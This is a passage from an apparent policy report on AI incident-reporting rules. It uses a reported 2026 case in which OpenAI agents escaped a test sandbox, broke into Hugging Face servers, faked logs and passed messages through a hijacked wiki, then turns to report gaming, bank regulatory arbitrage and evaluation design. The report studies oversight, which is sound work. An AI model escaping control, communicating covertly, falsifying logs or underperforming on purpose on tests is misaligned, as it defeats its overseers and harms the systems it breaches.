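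**Was this outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour?** It probably was. The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and subvert its controls, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

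**Did the incident show materially higher catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet because the damage fell far short of the mass harm in the statute. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the incident involved both, though not on the scale the law requires.

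California's emergency office concluded that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August. He spoke before the outside investigators published their findings about the faked logs. The decision may not be final, because Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

The EU duties fit this incident better. An intrusion into 41 production servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI signed. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, a first report would have been due by 25 July. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, which may not count as placed on the EU market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, was also involved.

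### What is known about the reports OpenAI made

Officials quoted in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before the public learned of it, which would put the briefing well within five days of 20 July. It isn't known whether OpenAI also filed a formal incident report in that time. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

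There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an incident report with California, but such reports are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't. The state's position is that OpenAI had no duty to file one.

The Commission did confirm that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a different event, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI sent the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the event "without undue delay".

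Staff also saw warning signs before the breach. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

If the law had treated the events behind the June alert as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, while the intrusion was under way. A short deadline could therefore have given a regulator time to ask questions before the intrusion, but only if the definition of an incident included escapes that caused no injury.

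The June decision is not evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a report. No known rule clearly required one then, and staff running a hacking test would expect some alerts that look like hacking. OpenAI published the warning signs and acknowledged that some could have led to an earlier response. The outside investigators can't determine what OpenAI's managers knew, because they agreed to study only events from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

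### What the state attorneys general asked

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, none from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, any earlier intrusions by its models, the notes its agents had left for each other, and any staff concerns about the safety of testing. They demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it had them under control.

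The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but they didn't cite any duty to report AI incidents. Later in August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios.

General laws of this kind can act as an *outcome check*, a rule that applies to harm or real behaviour as well as to the measure named in a requirement. A company can't avoid a consumer-protection investigation by arguing that its model's conduct doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. But such an investigation starts after the harm. In this case, the states began theirs after OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident.

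### Proposals for a wider definition

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the current laws is that a developer must know too much about an event before it has to report it. It may take an investigation to learn whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows higher catastrophic risk. They would require brief reports on a wider range of events, such as loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt, and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. A developer busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later.

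*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a proposed federal law, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), finds that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that a loss of control would be enough to require a report within 72 hours. On that reading, the Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable. The law would probably also produce many reports about minor escapes, which could make the important reports harder to notice.

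In August, OpenAI also asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal could protect established companies from competitors, but accepted that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI had already begun to pay for such monitoring, so the new rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Kimura's concern about small companies would carry less weight if California kept its $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties.

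### Five ways to distort a regular report

Regular reports give a developer more opportunities for gaming than incident reports, because it can adjust its method each time. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates how well different audit rules catch this kind of gaming. The simulated setting is loosely based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large online platforms report on how they moderate content.

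In the simulation, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The true figure drifts randomly from round to round, and a higher one looks better. The company also chooses how many cases to base its report on, either 1,000 or 100. The auditor commits to a rule about when to audit, and the company then commits to a way of reporting. In an audited round, the auditor knows the true figure and flags the report if the gap is larger than a margin for chance:

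*margin = ε + 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)*

Here *p* is the reported figure, *n* is the number of cases, and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator allows. The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error.

Burnat and Davidson tested five ways of misreporting and averaged the results over 30 runs. The last column shows what happened when the auditor checked every third report.

| Behaviour | What the company does | Result |
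|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | Average gap near zero; the auditor flags it 6.4 rounds after the first report |
| Fixed favourable definition | Adds 0.05 to every report | The auditor flags it at the first audit |
| Best of several definitions | Makes five estimates and reports the highest | Average gap of 0.045; the auditor flags it 2.7 rounds after the first report |
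| Smaller sample | When the true figure is below 0.40, adds 0.05 and cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 | The auditor never flags it |
| Honesty only when it expects an audit | Adds 0.05 in the other rounds | The auditor never flags it |

On average, the company gained nothing from delay because the true figure was as likely to rise as to fall. Delay would help a company whose results were steadily getting worse.

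Choosing the best of several definitions works like choosing the best of several leaderboard scores. The five estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the earlier formula predicts an average gain of about 0.046 (1.16 × 0.04), close to the simulated 0.045.

### Why a smaller sample hides the same misstatement

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stop 50% of attacks when they really stop 45%. The misstatement is 0.05. With no extra tolerance, the margin for 1,000 test attacks is:

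*1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031*

The misstatement is larger than the margin, so the auditor flags the report. For 100 test attacks, the margin is:

*1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098*

By weakening its evidence, the developer has brought the same misstatement within the margin of error, so the auditor accepts it. Auditing every report wouldn't help, because each one would pass. At a reported rate of 0.5, the misstatement goes undetected in any sample of up to 384 cases.

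A minimum sample size fixes this. Burnat and Davidson had the auditor flag any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases, and this rule caught the smaller sample at the first audit. At 500 cases the margin is 0.044, so a misstatement of 0.05 exceeds it. But the rule also flags honest reports about rare events, such as a report from a company that has only 40 incidents to report.

### Escalation and secret schedules

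*Escalation* means auditing more often after finding a discrepancy. In the simulation, the auditor planned two audits and audited every later round if either found a gap above 0.04. Against the fixed favourable definition, escalation left four misstated reports unaudited, compared with eight when the auditor checked every third report. But escalation caught the problem slightly later because its first audit came later.

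Escalation didn't solve the other problems. With the smaller sample, the gap set off more audits, but each report still fell within the wider margin. A company that knew the dates of the planned audits was honest on those dates, so the auditor never found a reason to escalate.

A secret audit schedule deals with that last behaviour, but random selection alone achieves little if the company can see the dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson had the auditor pick four of the 12 rounds at random. When the company knew which rounds would be audited, it was honest in those four and was never caught. When the auditor kept its choice secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company misreported every time or guessed which four rounds to report honestly. This is unsurprising, since a company that guesses escapes only if it picks exactly the right four rounds, a chance of 1 in 495.

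Frequent audits also produce false alarms. With a 95% margin, an honest company has about a 5% chance of being flagged at each audit, or roughly 19% over four audits. A wider margin lowers the four-audit chance to about 5%, but the auditor then takes 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reports using whichever of several definitions gives the best result.

These results show how the rules perform against behaviour that Burnat and Davidson specified in advance. All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the misstatement of 0.05 partly because it falls between the two margins. The simulated company has no profits or penalties and never changes its plan, and the auditor always learns the truth when it checks. The simulation therefore can't show which behaviour would be most profitable, or how often real companies do any of this. They didn't report testing a minimum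 sample together with a secret schedule, though the two address different weaknesses and should work together.

California couldn't apply any of these remedies to its quarterly summaries until they included a figure that the state could check. SB 53 doesn't require a summary to contain a particular measure or the number of tests behind it, and nobody has to audit it.

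## What banks did under several capital rules at once

The AI cases so far are individual disputes in which motives are hard to establish. Banks have faced overlapping limits for decades and report detailed figures to their regulators, so economists have been able to measure how they respond. In *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2018) counted at least ten separate capital requirements that the largest American banks had to meet.

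### Two ways to count the same assets

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks usually prefer to borrow because they find capital more expensive, so regulators set a minimum.

A risk-weighted rule demands more capital for riskier assets:

*capital ≥ k × Σ w_i A_i*

Here *A_i* is the amount of asset *i*, *w_i* is its risk weight and *k* is the required percentage. A *leverage ratio* rule gives every asset a weight of 1, so the capital requirement depends only on total assets.

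Suppose the risk-weighted rule requires 8% and the leverage rule 5%. A government bond has a risk weight of 0% and a company loan 100%.

| Capital needed per 100 of the asset | Risk-weighted rule | Leverage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond | 0 | 5 |
| Company loan | 8 | 5 |

A bank must meet both rules across its whole balance sheet, so it must hold the larger of the two capital requirements. A bank with 80 in loans and 20 in bonds needs 6.4 in capital under the risk-weighted rule and 5 under the leverage rule. The risk-weighted rule is binding, so swapping 10 of loans for bonds would cut the capital it needs by 0.8.

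A bank with 30 in loans and 70 in bonds needs only 2.4 in capital under the risk-weighted rule, but the leverage rule still requires 5. It could replace bonds with riskier loans, which pay more interest, until it had 62.5 in loans, without raising its required capital. Together, the two rules therefore encourage cautious banks to take more risk and risky banks to take less.

### Banks that became more alike

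Greenwood and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 large American banks. They first measured how far each bank exceeded four representative requirements at the end of 2016. Two of these apply after a stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession.

The binding requirement differed from bank to bank. Goldman Sachs was 5.6 percentage points above its ordinary risk-weighted requirement, but only 0.1 points above the leverage requirement after the stress test. Capital One's smallest margin was 1.1 points, over the risk-weighted requirement after the stress test.

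The same activity could therefore require very different amounts of capital at different banks. By their estimate, $100 of credit card lending required $10.50 of extra capital at Wells Fargo and $2.80 at Goldman Sachs. If capital costs up to 2 percentage points more than short-term borrowing, the difference raises Wells Fargo's funding cost for card loans by up to about 0.15 points relative to Goldman's. Even this small gap matters because banks compete largely on funding costs.

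Greenwood and colleagues then compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets in 2012 with how that ratio had changed by 2016. Banks with high ratios tended to reduce them and banks with low ratios tended to raise them, with a correlation of −0.72 between the starting ratio and the change. For every 10 points higher a bank's ratio was in 2012, its change was about 2.5 points lower.

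Banks with unusual ratios in 2012 might have drifted back to normal anyway. To allow for this, Greenwood and colleagues used the banks' 2002 ratios to isolate long-standing differences between them, and the result barely changed. They also found a much weaker pattern in earlier periods. Still, 13 banks is a small sample, and the researchers called their estimates of the capital charges crude. They didn't know how much harm the convergence did, but worried that banks might enter businesses they understood poorly, or become so similar that many got into trouble together.

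### Riskier securities under the leverage rule

*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) used better data on one rule. American regulators settled the details of a new leverage rule in September 2014, and it took effect in 2018. The study compared 15 banks covered by the rule with the next 18 by size. It subtracted the change at the uncovered banks from the change at the covered ones, which removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in interest rates.

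The study used confidential filings that listed every security each bank held, and matched more than 75,000 of those securities to their yields. After regulators finalized the rule, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the comparison group. A higher yield usually means more risk. The covered banks closest to the leverage limit also increased their holdings of high-yield securities by 8% relative to the comparison group. This 8% figure comes from comparing holdings of the same security at different banks, so it reflects purchases of riskier securities and not just sales of safe ones.

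The shift began in 2014, more than three years before banks had to comply. AI developers may likewise adjust as soon as they know what a law will require, so a study that only compares their conduct before and after the law takes effect could reach the wrong conclusion.

Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in loans. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that banks can add risk more cheaply and predictably by buying securities than by finding new borrowers. However, *Bank leverage limits and risk-taking in the mortgage market* (2021) found that banks under the rule did take more risk on mortgages, so Choi and colleagues' finding may not hold for every kind of lending.

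The rule did achieve its immediate aim, as the banks closest to the limit raised their capital by about 1.3% of assets relative to the comparison group. But Choi and colleagues found no clear change in the covered banks' overall risk of default. Some measures rose, while others stayed flat or fell. The riskier securities may have offset the safety gained from the extra capital.

### Banks that rated their own loans

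A risk-weighted rule has a different weakness, because someone must decide how risky each asset is. From 2007, German banks could apply to use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks, 45 of which took this option. They were in a similar position to an AI developer whose own tests determine whether its model needs stronger safeguards.

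Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its required capital. Both banks were estimating the same probability, so their estimates should have been similar on average. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital. For a typical loan, this lowered required capital from about 6 to 5.2 per 100 lent.

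The banks' estimates were also too low for the loans where they determined capital. The banks predicted that 1.8% of these loans would default, and 2.6% did. For their other loans, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the first group by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The errors in banks' default estimates were largest for the safest borrowers. The capital formula is steepest there, so a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same company.

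Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias was concentrated in new loans, and estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model. There may also have been a *winner's curse*, in which the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company offers the best terms and wins its business. The estimates on banks' books would then be too low even if every bank were honest. The best of several leaderboard scores is too high for the same reason.

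Banks charged higher interest on the loans with lower risk estimates, even when lending to the same company in the same year. This suggests that they knew about the extra risk, and makes a purely innocent explanation less likely. Supervisors could not see these rates. They also had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, which made a consistent bias harder to detect.

Regulators have since agreed on stricter minimums for banks' estimates and a limit on how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. In 2017, the European Central Bank (ECB) began a review of banks' models that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

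### Smaller balance sheets on reporting day

Banks can also meet a requirement by changing their position only on the day it is measured. The world's most important banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do the most damage. The amount depends on a score that reflects the bank's size and activities at the end of its business year. The extra capital rises in steps of 0.5% to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with €1 trillion of such assets can therefore hold €5 billion to €10 billion less capital by staying below a step.

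In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used detailed bank data and the same method of comparing changes between groups. They found that this rule explains about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives. That half equals 3% to 5% of global activity. Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that at year-end, banks subject to the extra requirement cut the exposures that count towards it about twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest at banks that were near a step in the requirement or had high extra requirements.

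The quick reversal is good evidence of gaming, since a bank that wanted to become less important would stay smaller. The ECB (2018) warned that such trimming could make banks look less important than they are and could disrupt markets when banks withdraw services at year-end.

The invented AI company that moved a sale from December to January to avoid SB 53's revenue test did something similar. In March 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, called the banks' practice "unacceptable" and proposed measuring more often and using averages over the year, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* (2024). An average would not help with the AI company's sale, because annual revenue is already a total for the year. It would help more with a safety measure that a developer could improve for a single day of testing.

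### Why regulators keep both rules

The main argument for keeping several capital rules, despite the ways banks can game them, is that each makes up for a weakness in another. A risk-weighted rule takes account of risk but depends on the ratings given to assets. A leverage rule ignores risk, so a bank can't lower its requirement by giving an asset a flattering rating. The American leverage rule was meant as a backstop in case banks underestimated their risks, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Rule Arbitrage* (2018).

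A bank with 100 in company loans that deserve the full weight needs 8 of capital. If its models reduce their average weight to 40%, the risk-weighted rule requires only 3.2, but the leverage rule still requires 5, which recovers part of the missing capital. Cutting the weights further would not lower the bank's requirement. The risk-weighted rule also covers a gap in the leverage rule. Under the leverage rule alone, a bank could sell all its bonds, buy risky loans and still need only 5, whereas the risk-weighted rule with accurate weights would require 8.

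Regulators have tried relying mainly on each approach, and the results give some support to this argument. The United States introduced a leverage rule in 1981 and moved to risk weights partly because the old rule encouraged banks to hold fewer safe assets. Many banks that failed or nearly failed in 2008 and 2009 had looked healthy under the risk-weighted rules, so regulators brought back a stronger leverage rule. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), which reviews later research, also emphasises the advantages of simpler rules such as leverage ratios.

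Greenwood and colleagues accept that banks game risk weights but disagree with the remedy. They would use a single risk-weighted rule with better weights, including weights above zero for government bonds, and let the regulator respond to what banks do. If banks suddenly bought a lot of one kind of loan, the next stress test could assume heavy losses on it. Banks would find this rule harder to game because they could not know every detail in advance. But this approach requires a regulator that notices changes in what banks do and is willing to act, and German supervisors missed a large bias for years. A fixed backstop is cruder but does not depend on the regulator noticing those changes.

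The AI Act's compute threshold can act as a similar backstop to its capability test, because a developer can't lower a model's training compute by testing the model badly.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banks' capital requirements are all measured in money, so Greenwood and colleagues could measure how close Goldman Sachs was to each limit and identify the binding one. AI developers have to produce reports, safeguards and test results, which have no common unit. To repeat this analysis for AI developers, outsiders would need to know what each requirement costs a developer.

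The difference also weakens the case against multiple rules. Greenwood and colleagues object to several limits on the same item, bank capital, but not to a separate rule on, for example, how much cash a bank can raise quickly. Many AI requirements concern different things, such as reporting an incident and protecting a model's weights, so the objection doesn't apply to all of them. This doesn't settle whether to merge the requirements that do overlap.

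Large banks also have supervisors who work with them continuously, can demand data on individual loans and must approve a bank's models before they affect its capital. Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to approve a developer's tests before the developer relies on them. Since banks produced biased estimates even under this supervision, AI developers could probably do the same more easily. They may not do so to the same extent, since Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some banks did not exploit loopholes in the capital rules at all.

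The most important difference is that a bank eventually learns from defaults whether it rated its loans correctly. If it predicts that 180 of 10,000 loans will default and 260 do, the gap is far too large to blame on chance in an ordinary year. A developer that underestimates a catastrophic risk may see no sign of its mistake. If it puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100, it still has a 99% chance of a year without one. Smaller incidents can expose an error sooner, as the Hugging Face breach did for the autonomy of OpenAI's models, but some dangers may not cause any smaller incidents first.

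## Test and enforcement designs studied in theory and simulation

Loan defaults give bank regulators a warning that regulators of advanced AI lack, so AI regulators need tests and penalties that are hard to game from the start. Three studies from 2026 examine how to design them, using a game-theory model of an evaluator and a developer, a simulated industry, and a theorem about which requirements a regulator can enforce. None of them measures how real AI developers behave.

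### Private tests drawn at random

A developer that knows what a test covers can improve its model on those tasks and neglect everything else. It doesn't need to see the questions, because knowing the kinds of task is enough. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest score. The evaluator wants the model that is best for society, which it values at:

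*u = Σ μ(f) × (the model's score on task f)*

Here *μ(f)* is the share of weight that task *f* deserves, for instance based on how often people need it. But the evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others from its own private testing.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, work that helps only on other tasks doesn't raise the developer's score. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee that the developer will choose the model that is best for society. They consider a model that doesn't have the top published score and add one unlisted task on which it is far ahead. If that task matters enough, this model is the best overall, but the developer won't choose it because another model scores higher on the listed tasks. This is a worst case, and a fixed test may do no damage where listed and unlisted tasks need the same skills.

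One proposed design keeps the list of test tasks secret and scores the model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer then has to guess what might be on the list. Suppose the evaluator can test only coding and law, while the developer also knows how to test medical advice and thinks the evaluator might too. The developer then expects a higher score from improving the model's medical advice, even though the evaluator cannot test it. The design therefore works partly because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

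How well it works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most:

*4B × TV*

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far the task weights the developer expects in the test are from the weights that reflect what matters to society. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, and runs from 0 to 1. If coding, law and medicine deserve 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight, and the developer expects 55%, 30% and 15%, *TV* is 0.05. With scores from 0 to 100, the loss is then at most 20 points.

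The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is useless once *TV* reaches 0.25. A slightly more careful proof gives a bound of 2*B* × *TV*, which is useful until *TV* reaches 0.5. Both bounds are useful only if the developer already has a fairly accurate idea of what society needs and expects the evaluator to test for it.

### What repeated tests reveal

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a public ranking. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-task test has an error of about 20 points and a 25-task test has an error of about 4. But the developer also sees 25 times as many tasks in the larger test, and after seeing enough of them it can work out what the evaluator tends to test.

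Truong and colleagues put a limit on this damage too. After the developer has observed *m* tasks, out of *F* that exist, the loss is at most:

*4Bm / (m + F)*

In the proof, the developer starts with the right beliefs about what matters and shifts towards what it has seen on the tests. After *m* observations, the tests account for a share *m / (m + F)* of its beliefs. *TV* can't be larger than that share, and substituting the share into the earlier bound gives the formula.

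The limit reaches *B*, and stops being informative, once *m* is a third of *F*. With 100 tasks and 10 revealed each round, it is 0.92*B* after three rounds and 1.14*B* after four. With the tighter constant of 2, it would remain informative until the tenth round.

The proof also gives the developer's starting beliefs the same weight as *F* observations, so the developer's beliefs change slowly. If the starting beliefs had the weight of one observation, the first round of 10 tasks would account for 10/11 of the weight in the developer's updated beliefs.

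The evaluator can respond by finding what its test misses and adding it. Truong and colleagues suggest finding gaps through users' reports of failures, reviews of which skills the test covers, and checks on whether models rank differently on different sets of tasks. In their model, the evaluator replaces a fixed share of its test each round with tasks near a gap it has found. Replacing 10% a round roughly halves the original mismatch after seven rounds, though some error remains because each correction is imprecise.

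The researchers tested these ideas on data from MMLU-Pro, a long multiple-choice exam for AI models. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed no skills beyond a particular four. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

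With a published test, the developer concentrated on the evaluator's four skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. With a random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. The advantage was smaller when the developer knew about fewer skills.

Over 200 rounds of the test without corrections, the loss from leakage kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. But it always stayed below about 0.006, on a measure where the one-round results were roughly between 0.25 and 0.55. The theoretical limit was dozens of times higher, so leakage may be a much smaller problem than the formula allows.

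Truong and colleagues also derived a formula for how many tasks to reveal each round. When the evaluator corrected its test slowly, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best in simulation. With faster corrections, the formula gave about 12, while 34 worked best in simulation and a wide range of numbers did almost as well. An evaluator could use the formula as a rough guide at most.

The skills came from real test results, but the developer's behaviour was simulated. Real evaluators may also be slow to correct their tests. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's public collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

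The game also assumes that developers want high scores and that a higher score reflects a real improvement. These assumptions fit a commercial ranking or a test of how many attacks a model's safeguards stop, but not a test of dangerous abilities, where a developer may want a low score. Keeping the tasks secret can't stop a developer from submitting a model that underperforms on purpose.

### What secrecy costs

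In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give an example of why evaluators hide their questions. GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older programming problems but none of 10 recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

Hidden questions make an evaluator harder to trust, though, because outsiders can't tell whether a test of "general intelligence" mostly measures programming, or whether the evaluator favours developers that pay it. The questions are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer can record them.

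The paper recommends keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For the SAT, the American college admissions test, the College Board keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly tests face-recognition software on data that vendors never see, and publishes the results.

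Hidden questions can also make a score less informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction on 10 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

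This happened because the hidden tests weighted the underlying skills slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a medical test is meant to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning, for an overall score of 67. If the hidden questions are half knowledge and half reasoning, the score rises to 70, though the model is no more useful to a doctor. When Dave and colleagues gave the hidden tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

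The benchmarks' weights were chosen by hand, so the 10-to-3 split doesn't predict results on real benchmarks. But the problem could plausibly arise in practice, and an evaluator could guard against it by checking that its hidden questions require the mix of skills it has published.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study "tune-before-test", a design that relies less on secrecy. The evaluator gives every model the same extra training for the task before testing it, so a developer gains less from having trained for the test itself. They prove that this ranks AI models by underlying quality in their theoretical model of the competition. The evaluator would need each developer's permission to train its model, and developers with private weights may refuse.

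### Firms that learn a clear rule

A private test makes part of a requirement unpredictable. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated a regulator that instead makes its rules clear enough for software to check compliance. Clear rules help firms avoid mistakes, but firms can also use them to work out how close to the legal limit they can safely go.

Each of 80 simulated firms repeatedly chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The cheaper strategies generally caused more harm. For example, ordinary compliance cost a firm 0.145 and caused 0.06 of harm, while exploiting a loophole cost 0.052 and caused 0.205. The firms learned from the rewards of their past choices and copied profitable competitors.

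The main measure was the share of firms just inside the legal limit:

*share = (number of firms with 0 ≤ limit − risk ≤ 0.045) / 80*

The limit started at 0.58, so a firm with a risk of 0.55 counted as just inside it, but a firm with a risk of 0.50 was too far below it to count.

The simulation compared five regimes. Two had fixed rules, one vague and one clear. The other three had clear rules that the regulator could change. An "adaptive" regulator adjusted the limit and the number of audits when harm or clustering rose. A "learning" regulator chose its changes by trial and reward, as the firms did. An "anti-gaming" regulator also varied its audit margin at random and used an outcome check. This check let it intervene when a delayed and imperfect measure of harm was too high, even if the firm was within the limit. Each regime ran 30 times, and the figures are averages from the last 30% of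 each run.

| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm | Share of choices that used a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| Clear, fixed | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 | 0.114 |
| Clear, adaptive | 0.409 | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.122 |
| Clear, learning | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Clear, anti-gaming | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 | 0.126 |

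Making the fixed rules clear moved firms closer to the limit and increased harm. More firms also broke the rules, so the extra harm did not come only from firms that stayed just inside the limit.

The regulator's own measurements showed the share of firms just inside the limit rising by 12 percentage points, from 0.281 to 0.403, when the real increase was about 4 points. They exaggerated the change because clearer rules also made the measurements more precise. Counts of AI models just below 10^25 FLOP could mislead in the same way if they compared the periods before and after developers began to report compute more accurately.

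Adjusting the rules reduced harm a little but had no clear effect on clustering, because firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator reduced both more, but it changed the rules far more often than the others, which would make compliance hard to plan.

The anti-gaming regulator reduced harm the most of the three, with no increase in its expected number of audits. To find out why, He removed its features one at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs:

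| Version | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Without random audit margins | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| A third more audits instead of either feature | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Without it, harm was almost as high as under clear, fixed rules. Random margins and extra audits each made only a small difference.

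Loophole use was slightly higher under the anti-gaming design (0.126) than under clear, fixed rules (0.114), and higher still under vague rules. But vague rules did slightly better than the anti-gaming design on both clustering and harm, so the design mostly offset problems that clear rules had created. This is a weak argument for vague laws, because the simulation leaves out many of their drawbacks, such as inconsistent enforcement and the cost of legal advice. OpenAI's dispute over its safety framework shows how hard it can be to establish a breach when the wording is unclear.

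The bigger weakness is that the model's costs, harms and learning rules are assumed, not estimated from a real industry. Some of the result also follows from the assumptions that clear rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more, and that they change how much harm loopholes do. When clarity made only the regulator's measurements more precise, the share just inside the limit was 0.376, slightly above the 0.367 under vague rules. When the band counted as "just inside" was 0.08 instead of 0.045, the anti-gaming design no longer reduced clustering.

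The simulation shows that this kind of gaming could happen, but not how common it is. Its finding about outcome checks also depends on the regulator being able to see harm. For a catastrophic risk from AI, an outcome check would have to be based on earlier signs, such as a model escaping a test environment.

### Requirements that a mixture of models can pass

The choice of measure can give developers another way to game a test, even if the regulator tests honestly and the developer can't predict the questions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a regulator that can see only a service's outputs. A developer may run several models behind one service and choose between them at random for each request.

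Suppose a rule requires more than 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. A developer has two models, and neither passes:

| Service | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | Fails |
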